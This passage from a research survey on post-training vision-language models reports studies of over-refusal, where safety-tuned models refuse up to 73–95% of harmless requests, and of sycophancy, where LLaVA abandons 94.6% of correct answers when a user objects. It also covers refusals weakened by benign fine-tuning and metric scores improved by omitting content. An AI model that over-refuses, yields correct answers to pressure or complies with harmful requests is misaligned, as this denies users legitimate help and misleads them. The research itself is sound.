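2. The VLM describes the masked image ten times. The image qualifies if at least five descriptions mention the missing object.
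3. The VLM writes descriptions of the qualifying images sentence by sentence. Where two versions share the same opening and then diverge, the sentence whose objects the detector can find becomes the chosen answer. A sentence with an undetected object becomes the rejected one.

DPO on these pairs teaches the model not to mention a sink just because it is describing a bathroom. To test this, Yang and colleagues collected about 800 masked images that had fooled every model they tried. They asked for a description of each image and, separately, whether the masked object was visible. The table gives the percentage of replies in which the model claimed the object was there.

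| Training of LLaVA-1.5 | 7B, yes or no | 7B, description | 13B, yes or no | 13B, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 | 68.6 | 69.5 | 67.9 |
| mDPO | 50.7 | 53.2 | 45.6 | 48.3 |
| Re-Align, which also contrasts images | 49.9 | 49.0 | 39.4 | 51.1 |
| SENTINEL, which also trains on single sentences | 38.3 | 38.8 | 56.8 | 36.5 |
| HII-DPO | 28.1 | 18.8 | 43.8 | 17.5 |

HII-DPO did best on descriptions, the task it trains models to do. The yes-or-no results are harder to interpret because "no" is always the right answer, so a model that denied everything would score perfectly. Masking an object also doesn't show that it's absent, and a person might reasonably guess that a bathroom has a sink behind the blank patch. The test therefore measures whether a model limits itself to what is visible.

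### Choosing only clean answers

Preference pairs often contain two flawed answers, and DPO can then reinforce the errors in the better one. In *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B VLM on 8,400 labelled answers to classify each answer as hallucinated or clean. The classifier also receives the reference answer to each question.

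The first round of DPO uses reference answers as the chosen ones, mainly to make the model's replies longer. In the second round, the model writes five answers to each prompt. The answer least likely to contain a hallucination becomes the chosen one, and the answer most likely to contain one becomes the rejected one. If all five answers contain hallucinations, or none do, the prompt is dropped. A pair gets a weight of 1 if the model has no preference between the two answers, and the weight falls towards 0.5 as its preference for either one grows.

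| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench replies with an invented object | MMHal-Bench replies with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| After the first round | 48.7% | 50% |
| Second round, reference answers as the chosen ones | 24.3% | 48% |
| Second round, own answers, no prompts dropped | 19.0% | 65% |
| Second round, own answers | 13.7% | 34% |
| Second round, own answers and weighting | 12.3% | 30% |

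The second and fourth rows differ only in who wrote the chosen answers, so comparing them gives better evidence for on-policy data than the OPA-DPO experiments do. Reference answers still halved the hallucination rate on Object HalBench, so off-policy data again helped, though less efficiently than on-policy data.

### More weight on particular words

DPO treats every token in an answer alike, although only a few concern the facts in dispute. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, give more weight to words that name objects. Their method, EMPO, also compares two answers, two versions of the instruction, and two versions of the image, one of which has objects deleted or replaced. On the same source data, 19.1% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's Object HalBench replies contained an invented object after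 DPO and 7.2% after EMPO. The figure was 10.8% without the image comparison and 7.5% without the extra weight on objects, so the image comparison mattered more than the weighting.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, look for words that the model fails to support with the image. Let $a$ be the next word in the training answer and $\hat a$ the word that the model would predict from a blurred image. Their method, UE-DPO, compares the scores $z$ that the model gives both words when it sees the clear image $v$:

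$$u = z(\hat a \mid v) - z(a \mid v)$$

Suppose the answer contains the word "ships", but the model would predict "buildings" from the blurred image. If the model still scores "buildings" at 6 and "ships" at 4 on the clear image, $u$ is 2. UE-DPO then gives "ships" up to 30% more weight in a chosen answer if blurring the image hardly lowers the word's score. In rejected answers, UE-DPO reduces the penalty on uncertain words that depend on the image.

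The model may be unable to detect the ships at all. In one training example, the chosen answer mentions other people who appear tiny in the distance, and UE-DPO trains the model more strongly to mention them. Zhang and colleagues accept that the model's visual perception may limit what it learns here. If Liu and colleagues are right about detail and resolution, such examples could even train it to guess at details it can't detect.

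UE-DPO's results also show that changing the dataset can reduce hallucination more than changing the loss. With RLHF-V's data, 22.9% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER descriptions contained a hallucination after DPO and 17.4% after UE-DPO. With RLAIF-V's larger dataset, the figures were 13.4% and 12.5%.

### Which results are comparable?

Nearly all of these methods have results on LLaVA-1.5-7B, but scores on the same benchmark vary between papers. On Object HalBench, RLAIF-V scores 7.8% in the HII-DPO comparison, 10.5% in its own paper and 16.0% in the UE-DPO comparison. Differences of a few points between papers therefore mean little. AMBER scores for this model vary less, at 15.7% and 16.2%. The following figures, including coverage of the objects present, come from a single comparison by Yu, Xu and colleagues.

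| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER descriptions with a hallucination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% |
| HA-DPO, with hallucinations inserted into rejected answers | 35.6% | 52.1% |
| mDPO | 24.5% | 52.4% |
| RLAIF-V | 16.2% | 50.4% |
| Classifier and on-policy data | 13.6% | 48.6% |
| OPA-DPO | 11.4% | 45.5% |

On the same test, HII-DPO reports 13.5% and UE-DPO 12.5%. With about 1,000 descriptions, these scores are too close to the classifier method's to rank the three. The main comparisons in both papers omit coverage. Such tables often list LLaVA-RLHF as a version of LLaVA-1.5, with a worse score than LLaVA-1.5. It doesn't belong in those comparisons because it started from the original LLaVA.

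### Better scores from saying less

In the table above, the three methods with the lowest hallucination rates also have the lowest coverage. CHAIR, the usual measure of hallucination in descriptions, doesn't penalise omissions. If a photograph contains a person, a dog, a couch, a chair, a book and a remote, a description that mentions only the dog gets the same CHAIR score as one that correctly lists all six.

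| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Objects named correctly | person, dog, couch, chair, book | person, dog, couch |
| Objects invented | cup, television | none |
| CHAIR, share of mentions that are wrong | 2/7 = 29% | 0/3 = 0% |
| Recall, share of objects present that are named | 5/6 = 83% | 3/6 = 50% |
| F1, combining precision and recall | 77% | 67% |

The CHAIR score is now perfect, although the model's perception has not improved and its description omits two objects it used to include. Repetition can also lower the score. If the first description had mentioned the person four more times, CHAIR would have fallen to 2/11, or 18%.

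*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) measured the effect of preference training on invented image content in four released versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. These include CHAIR-DPO, which builds its training pairs with the CHAIR score, and CSR, in which the model rates its own answers with help from CLIP. All the models described the same 500 COCO images.

| Model | CHAIR | Recall | F1 | Different objects named | Words |
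|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4% | 80.5% | 76.9% | 3.2 | 90 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 78.7% | 2.2 | 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 76.5% | 2.1 | 78 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 75.7% | 2.2 | 75 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 77.3% | 2.8 | 84 |

None of the gains in F1 is statistically significant. However, F1 weights missed and invented objects similarly, and someone who acts on a description may care much more about the invented ones.

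Lee then measured how much of the improvement the original model could achieve just by stopping sooner. Lee made it finish earlier by adding a constant to the end marker's score at every step, and raised the constant until the model's recall matched that of each trained model. At RLAIF-V's recall, the original model's CHAIR score was about 7.6%. Stopping early reproduced 6.7 of RLAIF-V's 11 points of improvement, or 61%. The share was 77% for CHAIR-DPO and 86% for CSR. On AMBER, where RLAIF-V's coverage hardly fell, stopping early reproduced only 20% of its improvement.

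The trained models leave out objects that the original model would have mentioned late in its description. RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR dropped 36% to 51% of the real objects in the last third of the original model's list, compared with 3% to 7% of those in the first third. The models don't stop early, since RLAIF-V's descriptions are slightly longer than the original's. Comparing descriptions of equal length would therefore miss most of the effect.

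Making these three models write more recovers few of the missing objects. When Lee lowered the score of the end marker, the models regained only 2% to 9% of the lost recall, and about 95% of the added mentions repeated objects already named. The original model's description still contained about half of the objects these models missed. Lee's remedy appends the objects that the original model names with high confidence. This restored recall to within a point of the original model's and kept the hallucination rate below the original's, although only 41% to 45% of the appended objects were correct.

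### Effects on other abilities

Preference training can also make models worse at answering ordinary questions, and how much depends on the method. In the HII-DPO comparison, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 58.2 on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, then 47.3 after mDPO, 55.1 after RLAIF-V and 58.2 after HII-DPO. On HallusionBench, a set of questions about misleading images and false expectations, RLAIF-V lowered the score from 46.9 to 35.4, while HII-DPO raised it to 47.7. Wu and colleagues found that the perception score on MME fell by 9% after DPO and 7% after EMPO, although GPT-4 rated the models' conversation higher.

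Yang and colleagues attribute part of the damage to training losses that contrast two images. These make the whole chosen answer less probable for the altered image, even the parts that are still true. If the alteration removes a sink but leaves the bath, the model learns to avoid mentioning either. Adding masked images to SENTINEL with such a loss cut its AMBER hallucination rate from 14.6% to 6.7%, but VQAv2 accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.0%.

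### Attributes, relations and long answers

Human raters find much smaller improvements when they count every kind of error. Their test contains 50 requests for descriptions and 96 questions, many of which need only a short answer.

| Training | Replies with an invented common object | Replies with any hallucination, by human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Muffin to RLHF-V | 50.5% to 12.2% | 74.7% to 55.5% |
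| LLaVA-1.5-7B to RLAIF-V | 54.5% to 10.5% | 67.1% to 44.5% |
| OmniLMM-12B to RLAIF-V | 19.4% to 4.5% | 52.7% to 35.6% |

The first measure fell by about 80% in each case and the second by a quarter to a third. The training data partly explains the difference. HII-DPO accepts a sentence if the detector finds its objects, so a sentence with the wrong colour or position can still become the chosen answer. RLAIF-V's separate claims can cover such details. RLHF-V's corrections reduced errors about position, but its main results include no separate figure for attributes. mDPO lowered Bunny's score on attribute questions. EMPO edits relations between objects in its training data, but its main results include no separate score for relations.

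Preference training can reduce invented objects in descriptions while making answers to direct questions less accurate. Zhang and colleagues trained the newer Qwen2.5-VL-3B on RLHF-V's data. The share of Object HalBench replies with an invented object fell from 43.2% to 30.6% with DPO and 16.7% with UE-DPO. But accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions also fell, from 90.0% to 86.2% with DPO and 85.1% with UE-DPO, a drop they attribute to the model answering yes less often. On MMHal-Bench's open questions, DPO slightly raised the hallucination rate, from 49% to 52%, while UE-DPO lowered it to 41%.

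Researchers still build training data from current models' own mistakes. *DreamRealm* (2026) describes training Qwen3.5-9B, with the vision encoder frozen, on 27,038 edited examples based on the model's hallucinations, along with the original examples.

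## What happens to refusals, confidence and resistance to user pressure?

Developers often train a language model to refuse harmful requests before they connect it to an image encoder. Visual instruction tuning then makes it refuse them less often, even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Safety examples or preference pairs can restore the refusals, but the model often starts refusing harmless requests too. There is less evidence on user pressure and confidence, especially for DPO.

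### Fewer refusals after visual tuning

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) compared VLMs with the language models they were built from, giving both the same questions as text only. One of the tests, XSTest, has 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that sound unsafe, such as how to kill a Python process. The table shows the share of each kind that the models answered.

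| Model | Unsafe questions answered | Safe questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 9.5% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, built on Vicuna | 26.5% | 91.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, retrained without harmful examples | 22.5% | 83.1% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 3.0% | 68.4% |
| MiniGPT-v2, built on Llama 2-Chat | 16.5% | 88.8% |

After visual tuning, the share of questions LLaVA answered rose by about 17 percentage points for both unsafe and safe questions. This looks more like a general tendency to answer than a lost ability to tell unsafe questions from safe ones. The test counts any reply without a standard refusal phrase as an answer, so some of the replies to unsafe questions may have been harmless.

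A safety classifier flagged 247 of LLaVA's training examples as harmful, but removing them recovered only 4 of the 17 points lost. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) filtered both the text and the images, then tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on what remained. On text-only tests, the share of harmful replies rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, while refusals of XSTest's safe questions fell from 68.0% to 19.6%. A classifier judged the harmful replies by their content, so the decline in safety is more than a change in how refusals are worded.

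Fine-tuning on text alone can also weaken refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning seven text-only chat models on harmless data. Training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 runs, and compliance with harmful requests rose by a median of 22 points. Training on data for a single task mostly had little effect. The likely cause is that general instruction data consist almost entirely of requests followed by helpful answers. Visual instruction data have the same pattern.

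Later training can weaken refusals further. Lou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think in Safety*, compared seven VLMs trained to reason step by step with the VLMs they started from. On three tests of resistance to adversarial requests, the rate of harmful replies rose by an average of 11.5 points. The change varied widely between models. On one test, the rate rose from 38% to 72% for LLaVA-CoT, built on Llama 3.2 Vision, but only from 59.6% to 60.1% for MM-Eureka, built on InternVL2.5. Reasoning did help some models notice risks that appear only when the image and text are considered together, and Kimi-VL's score on a test of this rose from 25.0 to 35.9.

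### What safety training restores, and what it costs

Zong and colleagues also built VLGuard, a training set of 2,000 images with about 3,000 instructions and answers. Each safe image comes with one harmless request and one harmful one, so the model can't learn when to refuse from the image alone. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard with and without ordinary examples.

| Further fine-tuning | Harmful requests about safe images answered | Safe XSTest questions answered |
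|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 91.2% |
| VLGuard only | 0.5% | 41.6% |
| VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples | 0.9% | 80.8% |

The ordinary examples prevented most of the over-refusal, and text-only examples worked as well as those with images. The safety examples did need images, since a model trained on a text-only safety set still answered 85.1% of the harmful requests about images.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that text models over-refuse because training links the harmless wording in harmful requests to refusal, so the models also refuse harmless requests that contain it. *Safety Mirage* (2025) raises a related problem for VLMs, arguing that their safety gains may depend on accidental wording cues in the training data and so be less robust than they appear.

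Training on preference pairs can also restore refusals. For *SPA-VL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected about 93,000 pairs of answers from 12 VLMs and had GPT-4V choose the more harmless and helpful answer in each. On their test, 44% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's replies were unsafe before DPO, 26% after DPO on 1,000 pairs and 2% after DPO on 5,000. The variety of answers also mattered. After training on about 10,000 pairs from only the three safest models, LLaVA still complied with 32.5% of the harmful requests in a text-only test, compared with 0.6% when the pairs came from all 12. A model learns little about what to avoid from a pair in which neither answer is unsafe.

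Lee and colleagues measured the cost of both methods in refusals of XSTest's harmless questions.

| Model and safety training | Harmful replies, text | Harmful replies, with images | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM built on Llama 2-Chat | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% |
| VLGuard mixed into visual tuning | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% |
| VLGuard after visual tuning | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% |
| VLM built on Tulu 2 | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% |
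| DPO on text-only safety pairs | 40.9% | 90.8% | 18.8% |
| DPO on SPA-VL | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% |

The treatments that most reduced harmful replies to text also caused the most over-refusal. The table doesn't show whether SFT or DPO strikes the better balance, because the starting models and the data differ. All the preference pairs concern safety, so these results don't show how DPO on ordinary pairs, such as those meant to reduce hallucination, affects refusals.

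Training on VLGuard last also lowered accuracy on MME's yes-or-no questions from 61.2% to 2.0%, while accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMBench fell only from 65.3% to 60.1%. Random guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, so the model had probably stopped answering yes or no.

#### The same problem in current models

In *SafeGRPO*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B on VLGuard. Its refusal rate for harmless requests on MOSSBench, a test of over-sensitivity to images and text, rose from 21% to 95%. Its score on ScienceQA fell from 91.9 to 5.6, partly because it no longer used the required answer format. They mention no ordinary examples in the training data for this run, so it resembles the VLGuard-only run on LLaVA.

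Their own method trains the model with GRPO. The model first labels the image, the text and their combination as safe or unsafe, and half the reward depends on these labels. It gets the other half only if it labels the combination correctly and then refuses an unsafe request or answers a safe one, so needless refusals reduce its reward. The trained model refused 20% of MOSSBench's harmless requests, and its average safety score on adversarial tests rose from 89.3 to 99.0 out of 100.

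Supervised fine-tuning can avoid most of the damage if the data are more balanced. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, studied models that can answer with a position in the image, which a robot or program may act on. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 78.0% of harmful requests when it answered in text, but only 9.7% when it answered with a position. They fine-tuned it on refusals in both forms, along with harmless requests and ordinary localisation tasks. Refusal rates rose to 92.9% for text and 96.5% for positions, but refusals of MOSSBench's harmless requests also rose, from 15.3% to 24.7%. Training a model to refuse in one form of output does not always teach it to refuse in another. When all the safety data used text answers, the refusal rate for positions fell from 9.7% to 1.8%.

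### When a user disputes a correct answer

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?*, measured it with 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images, covering ten subjects such as colour, counting and position. If the model answers correctly, the user disputes the answer and asks the model to choose a particular wrong option. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers the model then abandons. If the model's first answer is wrong, the user proposes the right one. The correction rate is the share of these corrections the model accepts.

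When the user objected, LLaVA-1.5-7B abandoned 94.6% of its correct answers. GPT-4V abandoned about 31% after mild objections and 57% after strong ones. Instruction tuning may contribute to this, since the user's objection is also an instruction to choose another option. InstructBLIP's rate was 68.8%, compared with 38.3% for BLIP-2, which lacks visual instruction tuning. But the InstructBLIP model was also more than twice as large, and in the two model families that Li and colleagues tested at different sizes, the larger model was usually more sycophantic.

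They then tried three remedies on LLaVA-1.5. The first was to prompt the model to be confident and stand up for what is right. The second was to replace 1,000 of its instruction-tuning examples with dialogues in which it rejects false objections and accepts valid corrections. The third was DPO on 10,000 examples of the same two kinds.

| Outcome | No remedy | Prompt | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
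| First answers correct | 84.7% | 84.7% | 88.1% | 84.3% |
| Correct answers abandoned | 94.6% | 86.8% | 25.4% | 5.4% |
| Valid corrections accepted | 98.6% | 88.2% | 42.1% | 1.7% |

DPO made the model keep its first answer almost regardless of whether the user was right. The reason is unclear, because the loss gave equal weight to accepting valid corrections and rejecting false ones, and a search over training settings didn't solve the problem. SFT produced the only model that accepted valid corrections much more often than false ones. That model may not have checked the image again, though, since models are often less sure of their wrong answers and may give them up more easily.

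Which model is best depends on whether the user's objections are right. If each model answers 1,000 questions and a knowledgeable user corrects only its mistakes, the original LLaVA ends with about 998 correct answers, the SFT version with 931 and the DPO version with 846. If a mistaken user disputes only the correct answers, the totals are about 46 for the original, 657 for the SFT version and 797 for the DPO version.

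DPO had one advantage in this comparison, because it used ten times as many examples. The training and test questions also came from the same dataset, and Li and colleagues tried the remedies on only one model. In both trained versions, attention to the image was higher in the upper half of the language model's layers. Increasing that attention directly, without training, lowered the sycophancy rate to 64.4%, but it also lowered acceptance of valid corrections to 67.0%.

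Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) also report, in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, that training text-only language models against sycophancy can make them less responsive to valid evidence.

Li and colleagues' DPO reduced sycophancy with preference pairs that explicitly targeted it, but ordinary preference training may increase it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that if human feedback favours agreement, optimising for it makes a language model more agreeable. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of one widely used preference dataset, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. The evidence in both papers concerns text models.

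### Does confidence still match accuracy?

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it gets about 80% of answers right when it gives them a probability of 0.8. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts $N$ answers into groups by confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right, which is 75%. It gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right, which is exactly 60%. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.09$.

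Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Uncertainty*, measured calibration before and after visual instruction tuning, using the probabilities that models gave to multiple-choice options. For LLaVA-1.5, they took the "before" measurement after connector training. These are the results on MMBench.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before | 54.2% | 44.8% | 0.118 |
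| LLaVA-1.5-7B, after | 74.1% | 75.7% | 0.075 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, before | 63.6% | 42.3% | 0.235 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, after | 74.1% | 83.6% | 0.101 |
| Qwen-VL, before | 74.2% | 60.4% | 0.137 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, after | 76.2% | 75.5% | 0.079 |

Calibration improved for all three models, but the 13B model went from being 21 points underconfident to about 10 points overconfident. ECE counts both kinds of error equally, although overconfidence may do more harm to someone relying on the model. On other image datasets the changes were inconsistent, but calibration improved more often than it worsened.

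On text questions from MMLU, visual training changed calibration only slightly, and the direction varied by model. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.253 in Vicuna-13B to 0.308 in LLaVA-13B, but fell from 0.134 in Qwen-7B to 0.099 in Qwen-VL-Chat. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a clearer pattern in text models, where instruction tuning and RLHF worsen the calibration of well-calibrated base models. The two findings are compatible because Vicuna had already been instruction-tuned. Before any training on images, it answered 41% of the MMLU questions correctly with an average confidence of 67%.

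For DPO, the evidence on calibration comes from text models. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that DPO pushes models towards overconfidence because it trains them to rank answers, not to match their probabilities to how often they are right. The formula for DPO's ideal model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose only two answers are possible, and the reference model gives the first a probability of 0.7. If people prefer that answer 55% of the time, its reward is about 0.2 higher than the other's. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal model multiplies the first answer's odds by $e^{0.2/0.1} \approx 7.4$, which raises its probability to about 0.95, whether or not it is true.

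In one experiment, a language model also became worse at recognising its own mistakes after DPO. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) reports that the model flagged 67.8% of its errors when checking its work before DPO, and about 45% afterwards. The paper lists several possible causes, including the lower sampling temperature used during training and evaluation, so DPO may not explain the whole drop. Flagging errors is also a different task from assigning accurate probabilities, and neither result shows how DPO affects a VLM's confidence in what it reports from an image.

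## Does post-training change what the vision encoder represents?

Post-training can change the vision encoder if developers leave it unfrozen. In the best-controlled comparison, encoders' features scored up to about two percentage points higher on standard tests after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It is less clear how much this improves a VLM's answers, because VLMs often fail to use visual detail that their encoders already supply.

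### The same model, trained two ways

Many earlier experiments compared an instruction-tuned model with the same model after DPO, so the gains could have come from the additional training. Song, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, gave both methods the same starting model. ("MLLM" is another name for a VLM, and they count DPO as reinforcement learning, or RL.) Their procedure had three steps:

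1. They joined a SigLIP2 encoder to a Qwen2.5 language model and trained the connector on 558,000 captioned images.
2. They trained the whole model on 3.2 million visual instruction examples.
3. They took 20,000 preference pairs from the data built for mixed preference optimisation (MPO). They trained one copy of the model with SFT on the chosen answers and another with DPO on the pairs, updating every weight in both.

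These are the scores for the 3-billion-parameter language model with SigLIP2-L/16, the second smallest of four encoders.

| Benchmark | Subject | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | charts | 55.1 | 65.4 |
| OCRBench | reading text | 56.8 | 58.8 |
| TextVQA | text in photographs | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| DocVQA | documents | 64.1 | 66.8 |
| MMVP | details that CLIP tends to miss | 43.3 | 48.7 |
| RealWorldQA | everyday scenes | 57.6 | 58.0 |
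| CV-Bench 2D | counting and position | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| CV-Bench 3D | depth and distance | 65.3 | 69.3 |

DPO's average lead is 4.2 points on the four text and chart tests and 2.4 points on the four vision-centred ones. On questions that depend mostly on knowledge, such as school science, the lead is only 0.3 points. Song and colleagues conclude that DPO affects the model's visual processing as well as its language model.

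Some of the gap probably reflects how SFT changed the model's answers, not what the model could see. ChartQA, which accounts for about 60% of the lead on text and charts, requires short answers, but some of the training answers are long. Song and colleagues repeated the experiment using only pairs whose chosen answer had fewer than 30 words. These are the results for the same language model with a larger encoder, SigLIP2-So/16.

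| Training answers | Text and charts, SFT | Text and charts, DPO | Vision-centred, SFT | Vision-centred, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | 62.7 | 66.0 | 59.7 | 61.9 |
| Under 30 words | 64.0 | 64.1 | 59.4 | 61.6 |

With short answers, DPO's lead on text and charts almost disappeared, but its lead on vision-centred questions stayed at 2.2 points. With a smaller language model, both leads shrank but remained. When 80% of the training answers were very long or contained special reasoning markers, the SFT model's overall average fell from 62.2 to 53.2, while the DPO model's stayed stable.

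The gap between SFT and DPO is also large on text-only tests, which don't use the vision encoder. On MMLU's exam questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 34.7 after SFT and 46.8 after DPO. Song and colleagues suggest that the training data overlaps with MMLU's subjects, but both methods used the same images, questions and chosen answers, so overlap alone can't explain the difference.

The clearest sign that DPO also helped models use images better comes from NaturalBench, the test with paired images. The 1.5-billion-parameter model got 16.5% of question groups fully right after SFT and 25.1% after DPO.

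### Testing the encoder by itself

To separate the encoder from the language model, Song and colleagues detached it after training and tested its features with probes. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from a frozen network's output. In linear probing, the classifier gives an image with feature vector $z$ a probability of belonging to category $k$:

$$p(k \mid z) = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot z + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot z + b_j}}$$

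Training the classifier changes only its weights $w$ and offsets $b$. A linear classifier can do little visual processing of its own, so high accuracy means that the features already separate the categories well. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the features may contain the information in a form that the classifier can't use.

The linear probe used a random subset of 50,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. A second probe tested whether the features also record where things are, using a two-layer network to label what each image patch shows, such as wall or sky, in scenes from ADE20K. The segmentation score is recall, the share of patches of each kind that the probe labels correctly.

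| Model | Post-training | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with SigLIP2-L/16 | SFT | 48.5% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with SigLIP2-L/16 | DPO | 50.5% | 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with SigLIP2-L/16 | MPO | 50.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | SFT | 52.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | GRPO | 53.9% | 35.5% |

DPO also outperformed SFT on segmentation for all six encoders that Song and colleagues compared, by 1.08 points for a CLIP encoder. The main ImageNet test used features taken after the connector, which training had also changed, but DPO still did better when the features came straight from the encoder. More training data improved the encoder's ImageNet score with DPO but not with SFT.

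These differences are small compared with the effect of the language model's size. With DPO, an encoder trained alongside a 7-billion-parameter language model scored 4.4 points higher on ImageNet than one trained alongside a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Song and colleagues think a larger language model gives the encoder a more informative training signal.

The GRPO result comes from a separate experiment that trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 1,500 steps with each method. GRPO also led on the benchmarks, by 4.3 points on text and charts and 3.4 on vision-centred questions. Song and colleagues report a smaller advantage for PPO over SFT using the released LLaVA-RLHF model, at 3.2 points on text and charts. According to their survey, LLaVA-RLHF's code keeps the encoder frozen, so such a lead can arise without any change to the encoder.

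### Why DPO might give the encoder a better signal

Song and colleagues looked for an explanation in gradient maps. For each patch $i$, with feature vector $a_i$, they measured the size of $\partial \mathcal{L} / \partial a_i$, which is how strongly the loss responds to a small change in that vector. When a question concerned one part of the image, DPO's gradients concentrated there, while SFT's were more scattered. When the prompt asked for a description of the whole photograph, both methods' gradients spread across it.

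The DPO loss may explain why, since any opening words that the two answers share cancel out of its gradient. In one pair, both answers to "Are there curtains on the window?" say yes and continue "The curtains appear to be", but one then describes a floral pattern and the other calls them white. DPO's gradient comes only from the words after that point, while SFT's includes every word of the chosen answer, and many of those words depend little on the curtains.

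This explanation is plausible, but the maps are weak evidence for it. They come from training on a single example for about 20 steps. They show where the loss would change the features, not what the encoder learns over a full run.

The main comparison can't isolate the effect of contrast either, because DPO has information that SFT lacks. The model learns from the rejected answer that a particular description of the curtains is wrong. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest extending SFT to use negative examples. They also point out that DPO trained on 3,000 pairs averaged 60.4 across 16 benchmarks, compared with 59.5 for SFT trained on 40,000 examples. The amount of text therefore can't explain DPO's advantage, but the extra information in the rejected answers still could.

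The learning rate also differed, at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for SFT and $10^{-6}$ for DPO. Different losses need different rates, but a higher rate usually moves the weights further, so some of the gap may exist because SFT damaged the encoder. GRPO doesn't show whether the rejected answers or the DPO loss matters more, because it has no written rejected answers but still lowers the probability of the model's own poor answers. It also trains on-policy. A useful control would use ordinary SFT on the same pairs to train a model to say which of the two answers is correct. If the encoder improved as much as with DPO, the rejected answers would matter more than the DPO loss.

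### Moving the trained encoder to a new model

Song and colleagues used their finding to develop a training method called PIVOT. It trains an encoder together with a language model, first on the 3.2 million instruction examples and then with DPO on 20,000 pairs, and keeps the encoder for use in other VLMs. This takes 18 hours on eight H100 GPUs. To test the encoder, they froze it, attached it to a new Qwen2.5-1.5B, and trained the connector and language model on other data. The scores are averages over 16 benchmarks.

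| Encoder | Original | Trained with SFT | Trained with PIVOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP1-So/14 | 50.9 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| SigLIP2-So/16 | 52.4 | 54.6 | 55.6 |
| SigLIP2-g/16 | 53.9 | 55.4 | 56.7 |

This test is closer to practical use than a probe, because a new language model has to use the features. With PIVOT, SigLIP2-So/16 outperformed the original SigLIP2-g/16, which has 2.5 times as many parameters. More than half of each gain also appeared with SFT, so most of the benefit came from training the encoder with a language model at all. DPO added a further 1.0 to 1.3 points.

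Some of the gain may come from the connector, because PIVOT also passes on the first layer of the trained connector. In an ablation, the trained SigLIP2-So/16 with an entirely new connector had an average score of 52.4, exactly the same as the original encoder, which would mean that the trained encoder alone brought no gain. However, the row may be mislabelled, because its four category scores are also the original encoder's, in a different order.

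The advantage shrinks when developers train the encoder again in its new model. With every weight updated, the original SigLIP2-So/16 scored 54.5 and the PIVOT version 55.2.

### Detail that the language model doesn't use

Better features help only if the language model uses them. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared how well tasks can be solved from an encoder's features alone with how well the complete VLM solves them. In one task, the model has to match a marked point in one photograph to one of four labelled points in another photograph of the same scene. To read the answer directly from the encoder, without any training, they picked the candidate whose features were most similar to those at the marked point.

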